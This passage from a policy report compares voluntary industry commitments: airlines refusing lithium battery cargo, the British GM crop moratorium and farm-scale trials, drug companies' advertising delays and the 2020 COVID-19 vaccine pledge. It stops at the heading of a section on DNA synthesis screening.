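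The American government could not simply impose a ban, because in 2012 Congress, after lobbying by industry, had prohibited battery rules stricter than those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards. The only exception required an international investigative agency to show that batteries had started a fire that destroyed an aircraft. The three burnt freighters were too badly damaged for anybody to establish this. As with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, firms could act without the proof of harm that the law required.

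Aircraft makers supported the refusals. On 17 July 2015 Boeing urged passenger airlines not to carry bulk shipments until safer packaging was developed. Its fire-protection specialist, Douglas Ferguson, told a pilots' forum that existing fire suppression systems could not stop a fire involving bulk quantities (AIN, 2015). Airbus and Boeing both recommended that airlines assess the risk before accepting any lithium batteries as cargo. The manufacturers could only advise, and many airlines kept carrying the batteries. That October, an FAA official said that airlines that flew to and from the United States and still accepted the shipments carried 26 million passengers a year.

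### A ban fails, then passes

On 28 October 2015, ICAO's panel on dangerous goods voted 11 to 7 against banning lithium battery cargo from passenger aircraft. The United States, Russia, Brazil, China, Spain and the organisations representing pilots and aircraft makers voted for the ban. Ten other countries and the airlines' trade association, IATA, voted against it.

Opponents of the ban wanted to leave the decision to each airline. Supporters replied that an airline might not know how many batteries it was carrying, because shippers did not have to declare small packages. The same problem weakened voluntary refusals, since an airline could break its own policy without knowing it. The battery industry had long said that the main problem was disreputable makers who ignored the shipping rules.

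The panel chose weaker measures. It agreed to limit how many small packages a shipper could bundle without declaring them, and to require that batteries travel no more than 30% charged, which makes a fire less likely. According to ICAO (2015), its president called the charge limit prudent enough while work continued on a packaging standard, and added that the batteries could still move quickly around the world.

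IATA voted against the ban even though many airlines had already stopped carrying the batteries. Those airlines would have lost nothing from a ban, and their competitors would have had to stop too. But IATA also represented airlines that still earned money from the shipments and had more at stake. The United Arab Emirates also voted against the ban, although its airline Emirates had removed bulk batteries from all its flights.

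ICAO's senior technical body, the Air Navigation Commission, overrode the panel on 27 January 2016 (National Law Review, *International Civil Aviation Organization Bans Bulk Shipments of Lithium Batteries as Cargo*, 2016). The battery makers' association called this an unprecedented departure from ICAO's procedures. ICAO's governing council adopted the ban on 22 February, and it took effect on 1 April. ICAO (2016) described the ban as an interim measure until the packaging standard was ready, which it expected by 2018.

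ICAO's decisions do not bind countries directly, though most countries follow them. PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2019) added the ban to US regulations only on 6 March 2019, after Congress had required it. For almost three years before that, an American airline that refused the batteries on domestic flights was doing more than US regulations required. The rule became final in December 2022.

### What it cost, and where the batteries went

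None of the airlines seems to have published what it lost. Delta's president, Edward Bastian, said that "in the grand scheme of things it wasn't a difficult decision" for a $40 billion company. Cargo Facts expected no major financial effect from United's first, partial restriction. Passenger airlines earn most of their money from passengers, and one battery fire could have cost them far more than the freight was worth.

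Most companies that depend on freight, by contrast, kept accepting the batteries. These included UPS and FedEx, the two largest air cargo carriers, even though UPS had lost an aircraft and its crew in the Dubai crash. Cargolux, which carries only cargo, was an exception and refused them. On the whole, the airlines that stopped carrying the batteries were those that least needed the revenue.

The refusals also caused problems outside the airlines. After Qantas stopped carrying the batteries, makers of defibrillators temporarily could not supply replacements to Australia and New Zealand. As many as 30% of the 5.5 billion cells made each year travelled by air, so shippers had good reason to look for other carriers. When Cathay Pacific stopped taking batteries out of Hong Kong, China Southern offered to fly them from nearby Guangzhou. Tesla was already sending its car batteries by ship.

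The Loadstar's *Cargo pilots call for ban as Boeing warns airlines of lithium-ion battery* suggested that more of the cargo might move to freighters. Nobody appears to have measured how much did. Any that moved went onto the kind of aircraft that had burned. The shift could still have saved lives overall, because a freighter carries a few crew members and an airliner may carry hundreds of people. But it would have put cargo pilots at greater risk, and their unions wanted the restrictions to cover freighters too.

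### Consensus and refusal

CAST probably could not have organized a refusal of battery cargo, because it works by consensus and airlines disagreed so sharply about batteries that their trade association opposed a ban. Delta and United did not need anyone's agreement, so they could act within months of the tests, but they could not stop a competitor from taking the cargo they refused.

The refusals had lasted little more than a year when ICAO's ban replaced them, so they are weak evidence of how long airlines would have kept refusing on their own. CAST has lasted nearly thirty years, and according to SKYbrary it now works within a wider US Aviation Safety Team. Its remedies mostly saved airlines money, and the FAA inspected its members whether or not they kept their commitments.

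Both efforts shaped the rules that followed, but ICAO's ban left the same main gap as the airlines' refusals. It barred loose batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft but still let freighters carry them, subject to the limit on charge. Before the ban, the pilots' union had asked for protection on both kinds of aircraft, and it complained that ICAO had not dealt with the danger to cargo crews.

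## Genetically modified crops: the British industry's planting moratorium

From 1998 until early 2004, nobody grew genetically modified (GM) crops commercially in Britain while researchers studied how the crops would affect farmland wildlife. British biotechnology companies agreed to this delay before scientists had run the main tests, whereas airlines refused lithium batteries after tests had shown what a fire in the hold could do. The companies also had products almost ready to sell, unlike the biologists who paused their gene-splicing experiments in 1974.

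Most of the products were herbicide-tolerant crops. *GM Farm Trials*, a UK Parliament briefing from September 2000, explains that such a crop survives a herbicide that kills most other plants, so a farmer can spray after the crop has come up. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, thought this might further intensify farming. The RSPB, a bird charity, feared that bird numbers would fall further.

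### A ban that ministers could not impose

English Nature wanted a three-year moratorium. The government planned to impose one but dropped the idea in April 1998 after taking legal advice. Jeff Rooker, a junior agriculture minister, said the government could not stop crops the European Union had already approved, according to *Government drops ban on GM crops* (1998) by the farming news service FWi.

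Ministers then tried to persuade the industry to act voluntarily. On 12 October, FWi's *GM crop moratorium looks unlikely* (1998) reported that industry leaders had refused. Yet on 21 October the environment minister, Michael Meacher, announced that the first plantings would be strictly limited and that scientists would monitor their effects. In Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament, he described an agreement "in principle" with the plant breeders, who had also promised not to introduce insect-resistant crops for three years.

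The industry negotiated through SCIMAC, the Supply Chain Initiative on Modified Agricultural Crops. BioCentury's *GMO cropping on ice* (1999) describes it as a group of organisations representing farmers, plant breeders, the seed trade and biotechnology companies.

It is unclear why the companies changed their minds so quickly. The prospect of a British ban cannot have worried them much, since ministers had just concluded that they could not impose one. But EU approval alone did not let a company sell herbicide-tolerant seed to British farmers. The variety also had to be on an official seed list, and the government had to approve the use of the herbicide on it. A company that would soon need these permissions had good reason to cooperate.

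In FWi's *Path is clearing for GM crop expansion in UK*, SCIMAC's spokesman, Dr Carmichael, promised to introduce the crops slowly "to ensure consumer confidence and acceptance". The companies also got publicly funded research and a government endorsement of SCIMAC's code for growing the crops, while the government got a delay that it could not lawfully order.

Public pressure grew after the first agreement. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which examines the ethics of new technology, recalled that the public had shown little anxiety about GM crops in January 1998. FWi's *Government delays GM crops* (1999) reports that by February 1999 campaigners were pressing ministers so hard that five Cabinet members wrote to every Labour MP to explain the policy. A group of MPs signed a motion, UK Parliament's *Five-Year Freeze On Genetically-Modified Crops* (1999), asking for a ban on commercial growing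 and on imports. Greenpeace organised the destruction of trial crops.

Meanwhile, supermarkets were taking GM ingredients out of their own-brand foods. Iceland did so in 1998, and other large chains followed in 1999. This gave the seed companies a reason to wait that was unrelated to government, since farmers would not buy seed for a crop they could not sell.

### The terms of November 1999

The first agreement lasted a year and ran out in October 1999, before the two sides had settled on a successor. Meikle (1999) reported in the Guardian that companies were still seeking the approvals they needed to plant commercially before 2002, the government's preferred date. On 5 November Meacher announced a new agreement, which covered plantings up to the end of the 2002 harvest. Hansard (2001) and Hansard (2000) give its main terms:

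- Companies would not plant GM crops widely until the trials were complete.
- Trial plantings would cover 20 to 25 fields per crop per year.
- The companies that held the legal consents would seek no direct commercial benefit from these plantings.
- Any other field-scale planting of the trial crops needed the approval of the scientific committee that oversaw the trials.

The agreement applied to all GM crops, including those that the EU had fully approved for sale. It did not cover small research plots, because they had separate legal consents. Farmers who hosted trials had contracts with the companies, which, according to Hansard's *Genetically modified crops*, were likely to compensate them.

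AgrEvo's communications manager called the ban a financial blow, according to a news report reproduced by IATP, an American farm policy institute. The company had spent millions of pounds on GM crop technology and had expected commercial planting before 2000.

A company that broke the agreement would have faced no legal penalty. In 1999 the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee proposed a firmer protocol that would set criteria for lifting the moratorium and prevent private deals between government and companies, according to the environmental news service edie.

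A deliberate breach would have been hard to hide, however, because a GM crop fills a field, only a few companies held the consents, and protesters were looking for the sites. For beet and oilseed rape, the companies were also largely bound by law, because they had only research consents, which required them to destroy the harvest. In January 2002 Meacher told MPs that the trials had followed the rules on disposing of crops, although officials were still reviewing one possible breach (Hansard, 2002).

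Accidental planting was harder to prevent. In the 1999/2000 season about 400 British farmers sowed some 5,000 hectares, far more than the trials covered, with Canadian rapeseed that they believed was conventional. About 1% of the seed was GM, probably because pollen had blown in from neighbouring farms in Canada. The government was also unaware of this at the time.

### Two halves of the same field

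The farm-scale evaluations tested whether growing herbicide-tolerant crops did more harm to wildlife than ordinary intensive farming. Researchers worked out the methods in 1999 and began the full trials in 2000. They chose farms from a list that SCIMAC supplied, aiming to represent the range of British soils, climates and chemical use.

Each farmer split a field in two, growing a conventional variety in their usual way on one half and the GM variety under SCIMAC's guidelines on the other. The halves had the same weather and similar soil, so any consistent difference between them probably came from how the farmer controlled the weeds. Researchers counted seeds in the soil, weeds before and after spraying, and animals such as slugs, beetles, spiders, bees and butterflies. They also surveyed the field margins.

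The programme covered 266 fields, according to *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, a later study that reused the data. The steering committee had planned spare sites, partly because it expected protesters to wreck some. Scientists published the results for the three spring-sown crops on 16 October 2003.

| Crop | Fields | Wildlife in the GM half | Government's position in March 2004 |
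|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | 66 | Less | Opposed |
| Spring oilseed rape | 67 | Less | Opposed |
| Maize | 68 | More | Approved in principle |
| Winter oilseed rape | 65 | Results not yet published | No decision |

The timing of the spraying explains much of this. According to SCRI, a Scottish institute that helped run the trials, conventional farmers sprayed mostly around sowing, so weeds that came up later could still grow and drop seed beneath the crop. In GM beet and rape, the later spraying killed those weeds too, leaving less food for the animals that fed on them. In maize the effect was the opposite. But *Invertebrate responses to the management of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant and conventional spring crops* (Haughton, Champion and colleagues, 2003) found that most broad groups of insects and spiders responded little to the difference in management.

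The trials therefore measured the effects of herbicides more than those of genetic modification, as Walgate notes in *Mixed results in GM crop trial*. Breeders can produce herbicide-tolerant plants without genetic engineering, and those would raise the same concern. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, later told MPs that the best and the worst crops for wildlife in the trials had both been conventional. The government had far less power over how farmers managed conventional crops than over how they managed GM crops.

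Critics also objected that a single season in each field could miss damage that builds up over several years of crop rotation. ACRE, the government's scientific advisers on GM releases, answered in its *Response to the report of the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee* (2004) that monitoring after approval would catch such damage and that regulators could then withdraw consent. That answer is reasonable only if somebody keeps up the monitoring, which is harder than promising it, as the American reactor guidelines showed.

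### The weedkiller on the conventional maize

GM maize might have looked better for wildlife only because the conventional maize was sprayed with such a powerful herbicide. About three-quarters of the farmers had used atrazine on the conventional half of their fields, and the EU was about to phase it out.

A team led by Joe Perry of Rothamsted Research reanalysed the data. According to The Independent, the team found that GM maize fields had about 1.5 times as much wildlife as conventional fields sprayed with herbicides other than atrazine, an advantage about a third smaller than the original one. Perry concluded that the end of atrazine use would reduce the benefit but not remove it.

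This conclusion involved some guesswork about what farmers would use instead. Only four of the conventional fields analysed had received no atrazine or related chemical, and weeds there did about as well as in the GM maize. If most farmers went on to spray like those four, the GM maize's advantage would largely disappear. Perry's team predicted that weed control would fall somewhere between that in these four fields and that in the other conventional fields.

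On 5 March 2004 the Environmental Audit Committee called the maize comparison "unsatisfactory, indeed invalid" (quoted in Greenpeace 2004) and wanted no commercial planting before new trials. ACRE complained that the committee had not called any of the trial scientists as witnesses, but accepted that more information on atrazine's replacements was needed. "Invalid" seems too strong, since the trials accurately compared GM maize with maize as most farmers grew it at the time. But the government had to decide about maize after atrazine, and there was little evidence to support that decision.

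Some critics blamed SCIMAC. In Green Lib Dems' *GM trials flawed from outset* (2003), the Liberal Democrat MP Sue Doughty said that the industry had set the terms of reference and acted as its own referee. The charge that it acted as its own referee is hard to sustain, because the steering committee was independent. But SCIMAC did have some influence, since it supplied the list of farms and advised farmers on the GM half of each field.

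### Approval and withdrawal

Beckett announced the government's decision on 9 March 2004. She had the trial results and the findings of a national debate that had drawn feedback from more than 37,000 people, few of whom wanted early commercial growing. As Hansard (2004) records, she opposed the GM beet and rape anywhere in the EU if farmers managed them as in the trials. She accepted the maize in principle, on two conditions:

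- The EU had to amend its existing consent so that farmers could grow the maize only as in the trials, or in some other way that did not harm the environment.
- The company had to monitor how herbicide use on conventional maize changed, and submit new evidence if it wanted to renew the consent in October 2006.

The variety, Chardon LL, belonged to Bayer, which had acquired the former AgrEvo business. It still needed approval for its herbicide and a place on the seed list, which required the agreement of Scotland and Wales. Beckett also wanted the GM industry to pay for any scheme to compensate other farmers for losses.

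Three weeks later, on 31 March, Bayer abandoned its plans to grow GM crops in the UK. *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (Times Higher Education, 2004) reports that the company blamed unspecified conditions and open-ended delay, which would make a five-year-old variety "economically unviable". The dates partly support Bayer's explanation. Beckett expected no planting before spring 2005, so the company could count on two seasons at most before its consent expired. But Elliot Morley, by then the environment minister, pointed out that the government's own economic study had found little short-term commercial benefit in GM crops. With stronger demand, Bayer might have accepted the conditions.

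### The freeze on EU approvals

European governments were also holding back GM crops, separately from the British industry's moratorium, and British companies had no say in that. After approving some GM crops in 1998, the EU approved no more until May 2004. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. The United States challenged the freeze at the World Trade Organization.

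Delays had started earlier. In December 1996, EU member states voted in favour of a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape that Meacher expected to include in the British trials. Almost two years later, the French government had still not issued the consent.

While the freeze lasted, the EU replaced its approval law with a stricter one, under which consents expire after a fixed period and companies have to monitor their crops after sale. In 2003 it added two regulations requiring companies to trace GM products through the supply chain and to label food and feed with more than 0.9% GM content. The British trials supplied evidence for decisions under the new law, which could include conditions on herbicide use. But the rules came out of the dispute between EU governments, and the EU would probably have adopted them without the SCIMAC agreement.

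In 2026 the UK and the EU still require case-by-case approval before anyone grows a GM crop commercially. Since 2015, EU governments have also been able to ban cultivation on their own territory. England exempts "precision-bred" plants, whose genetic changes could have arisen through traditional breeding, from the approval requirement.

### What the companies could have grown

The companies probably lost nothing from the freeze on beet and rape, which they could not have sold anyway. They may not have lost much on insect-resistant crops either. The EU had approved one such maize for growing in 1997, but the pest it resists did little damage in Britain.

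In 2004, ministers disagreed about why Chardon LL, a GM maize, was not being grown commercially in the UK. In February, Beckett told MPs that the EU had licensed three types of GM maize in 1997 and 1998, but that nobody could grow them commercially in the UK because no variety was on a seed list (Hansard, 2004). In May, Morley said that the maize "always had approval" and that the voluntary moratorium had held it back (Hansard, 2004).

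Beckett's account is more convincing, because she named the missing step and Morley was defending an unpopular decision. Still, the moratorium may be partly why the step was missing. A company that has promised not to sell seed before 2003 has little reason to get a variety listed quickly, and ministers might have found it awkward to refuse a listing in 2000, before the trials had produced any evidence.

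The companies therefore lost, at most, a few early seasons of one cattle-feed maize through the moratorium. AgrEvo's disappointment in 1999 was probably sincere, as it could not have known how long the EU freeze would last or how few British customers it would find. The companies kept their promise for more than four years, but they rarely had a legal opportunity to profit from breaking it.

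## Drug companies: delayed advertising and the COVID-19 vaccine pledge

Unlike the British seed companies, American drug companies are free to market a new product to the public as soon as their regulator, the FDA, approves it. In 2005 some of them promised to wait before advertising. In September 2020 nine vaccine makers promised not to seek approval for a COVID-19 vaccine until a final-stage trial had shown that it was safe and worked. Pfizer, Merck and GlaxoSmithKline signed up to both the industry's advertising code and the vaccine pledge, so differences in the firms' character are unlikely to explain why the code and the pledge turned out so differently.

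### Why politicians wanted a wait

The painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004 after researchers found that it could cause heart attacks and strokes. *Drug Risks and Free Speech* (Shuchman, 2007) describes its television advertisement, in which the figure skater Dorothy Hamill laced up her skates despite her arthritis. Scientists attributed roughly 100,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths to Vioxx and similar drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*. American drug companies had increased their spending on consumer advertising from about $800 million in 1996 to $4 billion in 2004.

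The case for delaying advertising is that it would limit the number of early users of a new drug while researchers looked for problems. A trial may be too small to reveal a rare side effect, which then appears only when many more people take the drug, and advertising brings in those people sooner.

Choosing the length of the delay is harder. In February 2007 Novartis gave the FDA pooled results from 29 trials of Zelnorm, its drug for irritable bowel syndrome. About 0.1% of patients on the drug had suffered a heart attack, a stroke or severe chest pain, compared with 0.01% on a placebo. A trial with 1,000 people on Zelnorm would have produced about one such case, which researchers could easily have attributed to chance. By then the drug had been on sale for more than four years, and doctors had written 2.1 million prescriptions for it in 2005 alone. The two-year delay that politicians had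 in mind would have ended long before anyone noticed the risk, unless somebody had used the time to look for it.

### Twelve months, or "an appropriate amount of time"

Bristol-Myers Squibb acted first, announcing in June 2005 that it would not advertise new drugs to consumers during their first 12 months on the market. A spokesman quoted in KFF Health News' *Bristol-Myers Squibb Will Delay DTC Advertisements for New Products* said the company wanted doctors to be comfortable with a treatment, and to know which patients it suited, before mass advertising began.

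According to the trade magazine MM&M, the ban covered television, radio and print advertisements that named the drug, but Bristol-Myers Squibb could still run advertisements about the disease and reach patients in more targeted ways. It also planned to concentrate on doctors during the wait. Drug companies already spent more on promotion to doctors and hospital pharmacists than on advertising to consumers, $6.8 billion against $4.2 billion in 2005, by the Congressional Research Service's figures. The company therefore made a real concession but kept its main means of selling a new drug.

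Its promise was at least easy to check, because anyone who knew when a drug went on sale could see whether an advertisement appeared within a year. The only penalty for breaking it was embarrassment.

In July Bill Frist, the Republican leader in the Senate, called for a voluntary two-year wait before advertising drugs to consumers. He also asked Congress's auditors to study how the FDA regulated drug advertising. California Healthline's *Frist Calls for Voluntary Moratorium on DTC Advertising for Prescription Drugs* reports the view that his call might be a way to make the industry toughen a code it was then drafting. The FDA had made a similar request in 1983, when its commissioner asked companies for a voluntary moratorium on consumer advertising while the agency studied the subject. Two years later the agency concluded that its existing standards were sufficient.

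The industry's trade association, PhRMA, released its advertising code in August 2005. KFF Health News' *23 Drug Companies Agree to New Guidelines on Advertising* reports that 23 companies had already agreed to follow it. Under the sixth of the 15 principles in PhRMA (2005), companies should spend "an appropriate amount of time" educating health professionals about a new drug before they advertise it to the public. PhRMA's chief executive, Billy Tauzin, called this commitment the "centerpiece", according to MDedge's *Drug Industry DTC Ad Guidelines Draw Criticism*.

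PhRMA did not set a single waiting period for all medicines, arguing that one could keep useful information from patients after doctors had already learned about a drug. Each company would decide how long to delay advertising, considering how new the treatment was, how complicated its risks were and how much doctors knew about the disease.

That is a reasonable argument against one fixed period for every drug, but without a fixed period, a company could hardly break the principle. A firm that began advertising after a month could say that doctors were already well informed, and outsiders had no standard by which to contradict it. The Los Angeles Times' *Drug Makers Set Voluntary Curbs on TV, Other Ads* noted that many people considered a specific wait a crucial reform, and that the plan did not include one.

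By 2007 Pfizer had said it would wait at least six months before advertising a new drug. Shuchman cites a marketing information service's finding that companies waited an average of 15 months after approval. A few drugs advertised very late could have pulled that average up, and campaigns generally began within a year. Still, the average suggests that a minimum of six or twelve months would have changed little for many companies. It would have delayed the companies quickest to advertise, which were the ones that worried critics.

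### Why Congress did not impose a wait

In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, the medical arm of the National Academies, recommended that new drugs carry a special symbol on their labels, like the black triangle used in Britain. The FDA would restrict consumer advertising while the symbol applied, which Shuchman gives as the first two years. The Institute's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) also warned that changing the law would not be enough, because the FDA needed more money and trained staff to oversee advertising.

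Two drug-safety bills in 2007 would have let the FDA block consumer advertising for a new drug. Senators Edward Kennedy and Michael Enzi sponsored one, and Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey sponsored the other. In a survey that March, 59% of respondents strongly agreed that the FDA should ban advertisements for drugs with safety problems.

The main obstacle was the constitutional protection of free speech. Since 1980 American courts have judged bans on advertising by asking whether the advertising misleads people, whether the ban directly serves a substantial public interest, and whether a milder measure would work. In 2002 the Supreme Court applied this test and voted five to four to strike down a ban on advertising drugs that pharmacists mix for individual patients.

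A court might prefer a milder measure, such as a special label, to limits on advertising. The Institute of Medicine had recommended both, so an opponent could have argued that the label made the limits unnecessary. An industry coalition told MM&M, in *IOM report urges two-year moratorium on DTC for new Rx drugs*, that a two-year blackout "clearly violates the First Amendment". The same article carried a more practical objection, that fewer than 3% of approved drugs had been withdrawn for safety problems in 20 years, so a general ban would stop companies from advertising many safe drugs.

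Waxman's health counsel, Rachel Sher, agreed that a blanket ban was impossible but thought the courts would accept one that the FDA applied only to particular drugs. Most of the legal scholars Shuchman interviewed doubted that the courts would. Robert Post of Yale suggested restricting the prescription of new drugs as well as their advertising, which he thought would "probably" be constitutional. That would have been a much larger change than the one Congress was considering.

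The law Congress passed in 2007 did not require companies to wait before advertising new drugs. It introduced fees to fund the FDA's advisory reviews of television advertisements, gave the government more power to require disclosures, and set civil penalties for false or misleading advertisements. In May 2009 the Congressional Research Service still listed a ban on advertising newly approved drugs among the measures that would need new legislation. Like the British ministers who wanted to stop GM planting, American legislators could ask companies to hold back more easily than they could order them to.

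### The audience for Viagra advertisements

PhRMA's board revised the code on 10 December 2008, and the changes took effect in March 2009, according to Ropes & Gray's *PhRMA Enhances Voluntary Guidelines on Direct to Consumer Advertising* (2008). Tauzin presented the changes as a response to lawmakers, doctors and others. Some lawmakers said the changes did not go far enough, according to KFF Health News' *PhRMA Announces Updated Voluntary Restrictions on Direct-to-Consumer Advertising*.

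In 2005 PhRMA had said that companies should place advertisements unsuitable for children where they could expect about 80% of the audience to be adults. The revised code raised this to 90%. Researchers could check this figure, unlike the promise to educate doctors for an appropriate time.

Denis Arnold and James Oakley, two business-school professors, checked compliance with the industry's advertising code for Viagra, Cialis and Levitra, the leading drugs for erectile dysfunction. RAPS's *Despite Industry Guidelines, Erectile Dysfunction Ads Viewed by Kids 102 Billion Times* (2013) describes their method. They collected 24 television commercials and 17 print advertisements from 2006 to the end of 2009 and compared their content with the code. They also used data from Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, to see who was watching when the commercials ran.

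UNC Charlotte's *Sex, Lies and Television?*, a release from Arnold's university, gives the results for the principles they could assess:

| Drug | Consistently broken | Partly kept | Fully kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cialis | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Viagra | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Levitra | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The companies followed the code most closely where it repeated the law. According to MM&M's *Razzed for lax DTC self-policing, PhRMA accentuates the positive*, the advertisements were largely accurate and balanced and disclosed the drugs' main risks, as the FDA already required. They generally left out information about other treatments, the disease and help for uninsured patients, which only the code called for.

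The most widely reported finding was that children had seen the commercials more than 100 billion times. This is a poor measure of violations, because the code allowed children to be part of the audience. Total views were about 500 billion, according to the university release. If children made up exactly 20% of every audience, they would account for 100 billion of those views without any breach of the original rule. A better measure is how often children's share of an audience exceeded the limit.

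The evidence here is stronger, but the trend needs careful interpretation. RAPS reports that before 2009, between 80% and 95% of the advertisements were properly placed. Violations rose sharply early that year, soon passing 70% for Cialis. RAPS links the rise to aggressive marketing of Viagra, but the limit also became stricter in March. The same commercial, with an 85% adult audience, would have met the standard in February and broken it in April. Part of the rise may therefore reflect companies ignoring the stricter rule, which is still a failure to comply because they had three months' notice.

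PhRMA had set up an office to receive complaints, pass them to the company concerned and publish reports. Pharma Marketing Network's *ED Drug Advertisers “Cockblocked” PhRMA’s DTC Guiding Principle #13*, a trade blog post whose author had his own grievances against the office, quotes Arnold and Oakley's account of trying to use it. They posted their comments in March 2010, sent them again in May and July, and got a fax through on the eleventh attempt. By the end of 2012 neither PhRMA nor any of the companies had replied.

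### Whether the code blocked a law

Arnold and Oakley accused the industry of a "deceptive blocking strategy", in which a trade association adopts a code because it fears regulation, its members routinely break the code, and the association does not enforce it. The companies then appear to meet public expectations without making the internal changes needed to meet them.

Their best evidence of deception comes from 2009, when Representative James Moran introduced a bill to restrict advertisements for these drugs. Each company responded that it met the 90% standard. The Nielsen data contradicted this for every quarter of the study. The companies could have checked the audience figures before responding, so they were at best careless.

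It is harder to show that the code kept Congress from passing a law, which is the usual difficulty with claims that voluntary rules replaced binding ones. Arnold believed that the code had largely succeeded in this. The 2005 code came a few weeks after Frist's speech, so the industry probably hoped to prevent legislation. But a mandatory waiting period would have faced the constitutional objection even if PhRMA had never written a code. Rules to keep sexual advertisements away from children might have had a better chance in court, so the claim is more convincing for Moran's bill than for the waiting period.

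PhRMA replied that the study discounted the benefits of advertising. It pointed to the high compliance on safety information and said its members went beyond the law by sending advertisements to the FDA for review. It also promised to improve its handling of complaints. Lilly, which makes Cialis, said it was difficult to comment without fully understanding the study's design, and Pfizer said it always intended to comply. None of them offered different audience figures in the statements MM&M printed. The magazine thought the companies could challenge many of the smaller findings, but called the study "a pretty damning assessment" if taken at face value.

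In a second study, *Self-Regulation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Arnold and Oakley analysed Nielsen data from 2010 to 2015 and found that the companies missed the standard in every quarter, including during the almost three years after the first results were published. UNC Charlotte's *Drug companies’ sexually explicit ads reaching too many youngsters* (2019) gives a total of more than five billion views by children, but also an average of 35,000 to 40,000 a day, which would add up to fewer than 90 million over the period. These totals should be treated with caution. The finding on audience share matters more, and it agrees with the first study.

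Neither study tested the promise to educate doctors first, because the three drugs were well established and the promise included no number to test. PhRMA's *Guiding Principles Direct to Consumer Advertisements About Prescription Medicines* (2018), a later version of the code, took effect in April 2019 and is still voluntary. More than twenty years after Frist's speech, each company still appears to decide for itself whether to wait a fixed period before advertising a new drug.

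### Nine signatures in September 2020

Vaccine makers faced the opposite demand in 2020, when politicians wanted them to hurry. The news site BGR noted reports at the time that President Trump's administration might want to authorise a vaccine before the election on 3 November. The FDA can grant an emergency use authorisation faster than a full approval, and many people suspected it might come under pressure to grant one too early.

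On 8 September the chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi published a joint pledge. News of it had leaked three days earlier, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nine Biopharma Companies Sign Pledge*. Dyer describes the pledge in *Covid-19* as a promise not to bow to political pressure. He also mentions an open letter on political considerations that seven industry chief executives had published the week before the pledge.

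BioNTech's *Biopharma Leaders Unite to Stand with Science* (2020) gives the text. The companies promised to:

- put the safety and well-being of vaccinated people first;
- keep to high scientific and ethical standards in trials and manufacturing;
- apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a Phase 3 trial had demonstrated safety and efficacy;
- work towards a sufficient supply and range of vaccines, including some suitable for use worldwide.

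Only the third promise was specific enough for an outsider to tell if a company had broken it. A Phase 3 trial is the large final test of a new medicine, in which researchers randomly assign volunteers to receive it or a comparison treatment. Companies could not plausibly claim to have finished a trial that never took place, and they would have had to show the FDA the data.

The pledge added little to what the FDA already demanded. In it, the chief executives acknowledged that the agency required evidence from large, randomised trials, and they tied their own standard to the agency's requirements. The pledge could make a difference only if the FDA lowered those requirements, because otherwise an early application would have failed anyway. Officials would find it awkward to authorise a vaccine whose maker refused to apply, so nine companies acting together could deny the government an early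 vaccine even if its regulator was willing to approve one.

The companies had commercial reasons to want the pledge. They needed healthy people to agree to an injection, and distrust of one hurried vaccine could easily have spread to the others. They said they hoped the pledge would help ensure public confidence. Each also got some assurance that its leading rivals would not use a political shortcut to reach the market first.

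### Whether the pledge slowed anyone

The pledge did not specify how long a company had to monitor its volunteers. In its October guidance, the FDA asked for a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose, which meant that at least half the volunteers had to be two months past their final injection. If the median volunteer had that injection on 1 October, the company could not meet the request before 1 December, regardless of its early results or spending.

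Pfizer had the most ambitious timetable. In September its chief executive said the company would probably know by the end of October whether its vaccine worked. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November, once it had the two months of safety data.

Pfizer thus applied about three weeks after the date it had forecast for a result, but the safety requirement does not explain most of that gap. The forecast did not cover the time needed to apply, and the result came late. The follow-up request probably delayed the application by at most eleven days after the first results, and Pfizer would have needed some of that time to prepare its documents. This delay came from the FDA's guidance, and there is no sign that the pledge alone made Pfizer wait.

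Russia had approved a vaccine in August, before Phase 3 trials. China had allowed emergency use of three vaccines for some groups while their final trials continued, according to BGR. Neither decision seems to have led the nine companies to apply early. Russian approval did not help anyone sell a vaccine in the United States, where the FDA controlled entry to the market. The companies could therefore ignore a competitor that took a short cut elsewhere, which firms cannot do when they all sell into the same unregulated market.

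### Why the same companies behaved differently

Precision explains only part of the difference between the two commitments. The promise to wait "an appropriate amount of time" was too vague to enforce. But a clear standard only makes breaches visible; it doesn't give anyone a reason to stop. The limit on child audiences was exact and Nielsen measured those audiences, yet companies broke the limit for years, even after researchers had published the figures.

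The FDA's power over sales seems more important. A company could still sell Viagra after placing a commercial in the wrong programme, but it could not sell a vaccine in the United States without first satisfying the agency that the trial was adequate. The advertising study supports this, since companies mostly kept the principles that matched FDA requirements and neglected the others. Companies also had less to gain from restraint in advertising, because parents' annoyance at a commercial was unlikely to reduce sales of the drug to adults, while a vaccine that failed after a rushed approval might have damaged the whole industry.

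The vaccine pledge's shorter duration also made it easier to keep. Pfizer had to keep its main promise for about ten weeks, under intense public scrutiny, and fulfilled it when it applied with its trial results. The advertising code had no end point, and companies were tempted to reach a larger audience with every new campaign.

Because these differences were all present at once, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. It also does not show whether the vaccine makers would have kept their pledge if doing so had put them at a serious disadvantage. They would have faced that choice only if the FDA had invited an early application and at least one company had believed that a rival was about to accept.

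## DNA synthesis: voluntary screening of orders since 2009

Unlike vaccine makers, which need the FDA's approval to sell their products in the United States, companies that make DNA to order can sell most genes without government approval. Some DNA companies have nevertheless screened their orders since the early 2000s, in case a customer wants the DNA for a weapon. In 2009 the largest of them agreed on a common screening method. They still screen orders, and several now want Congress to require every competitor to do so.

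### What the companies sell and what they check

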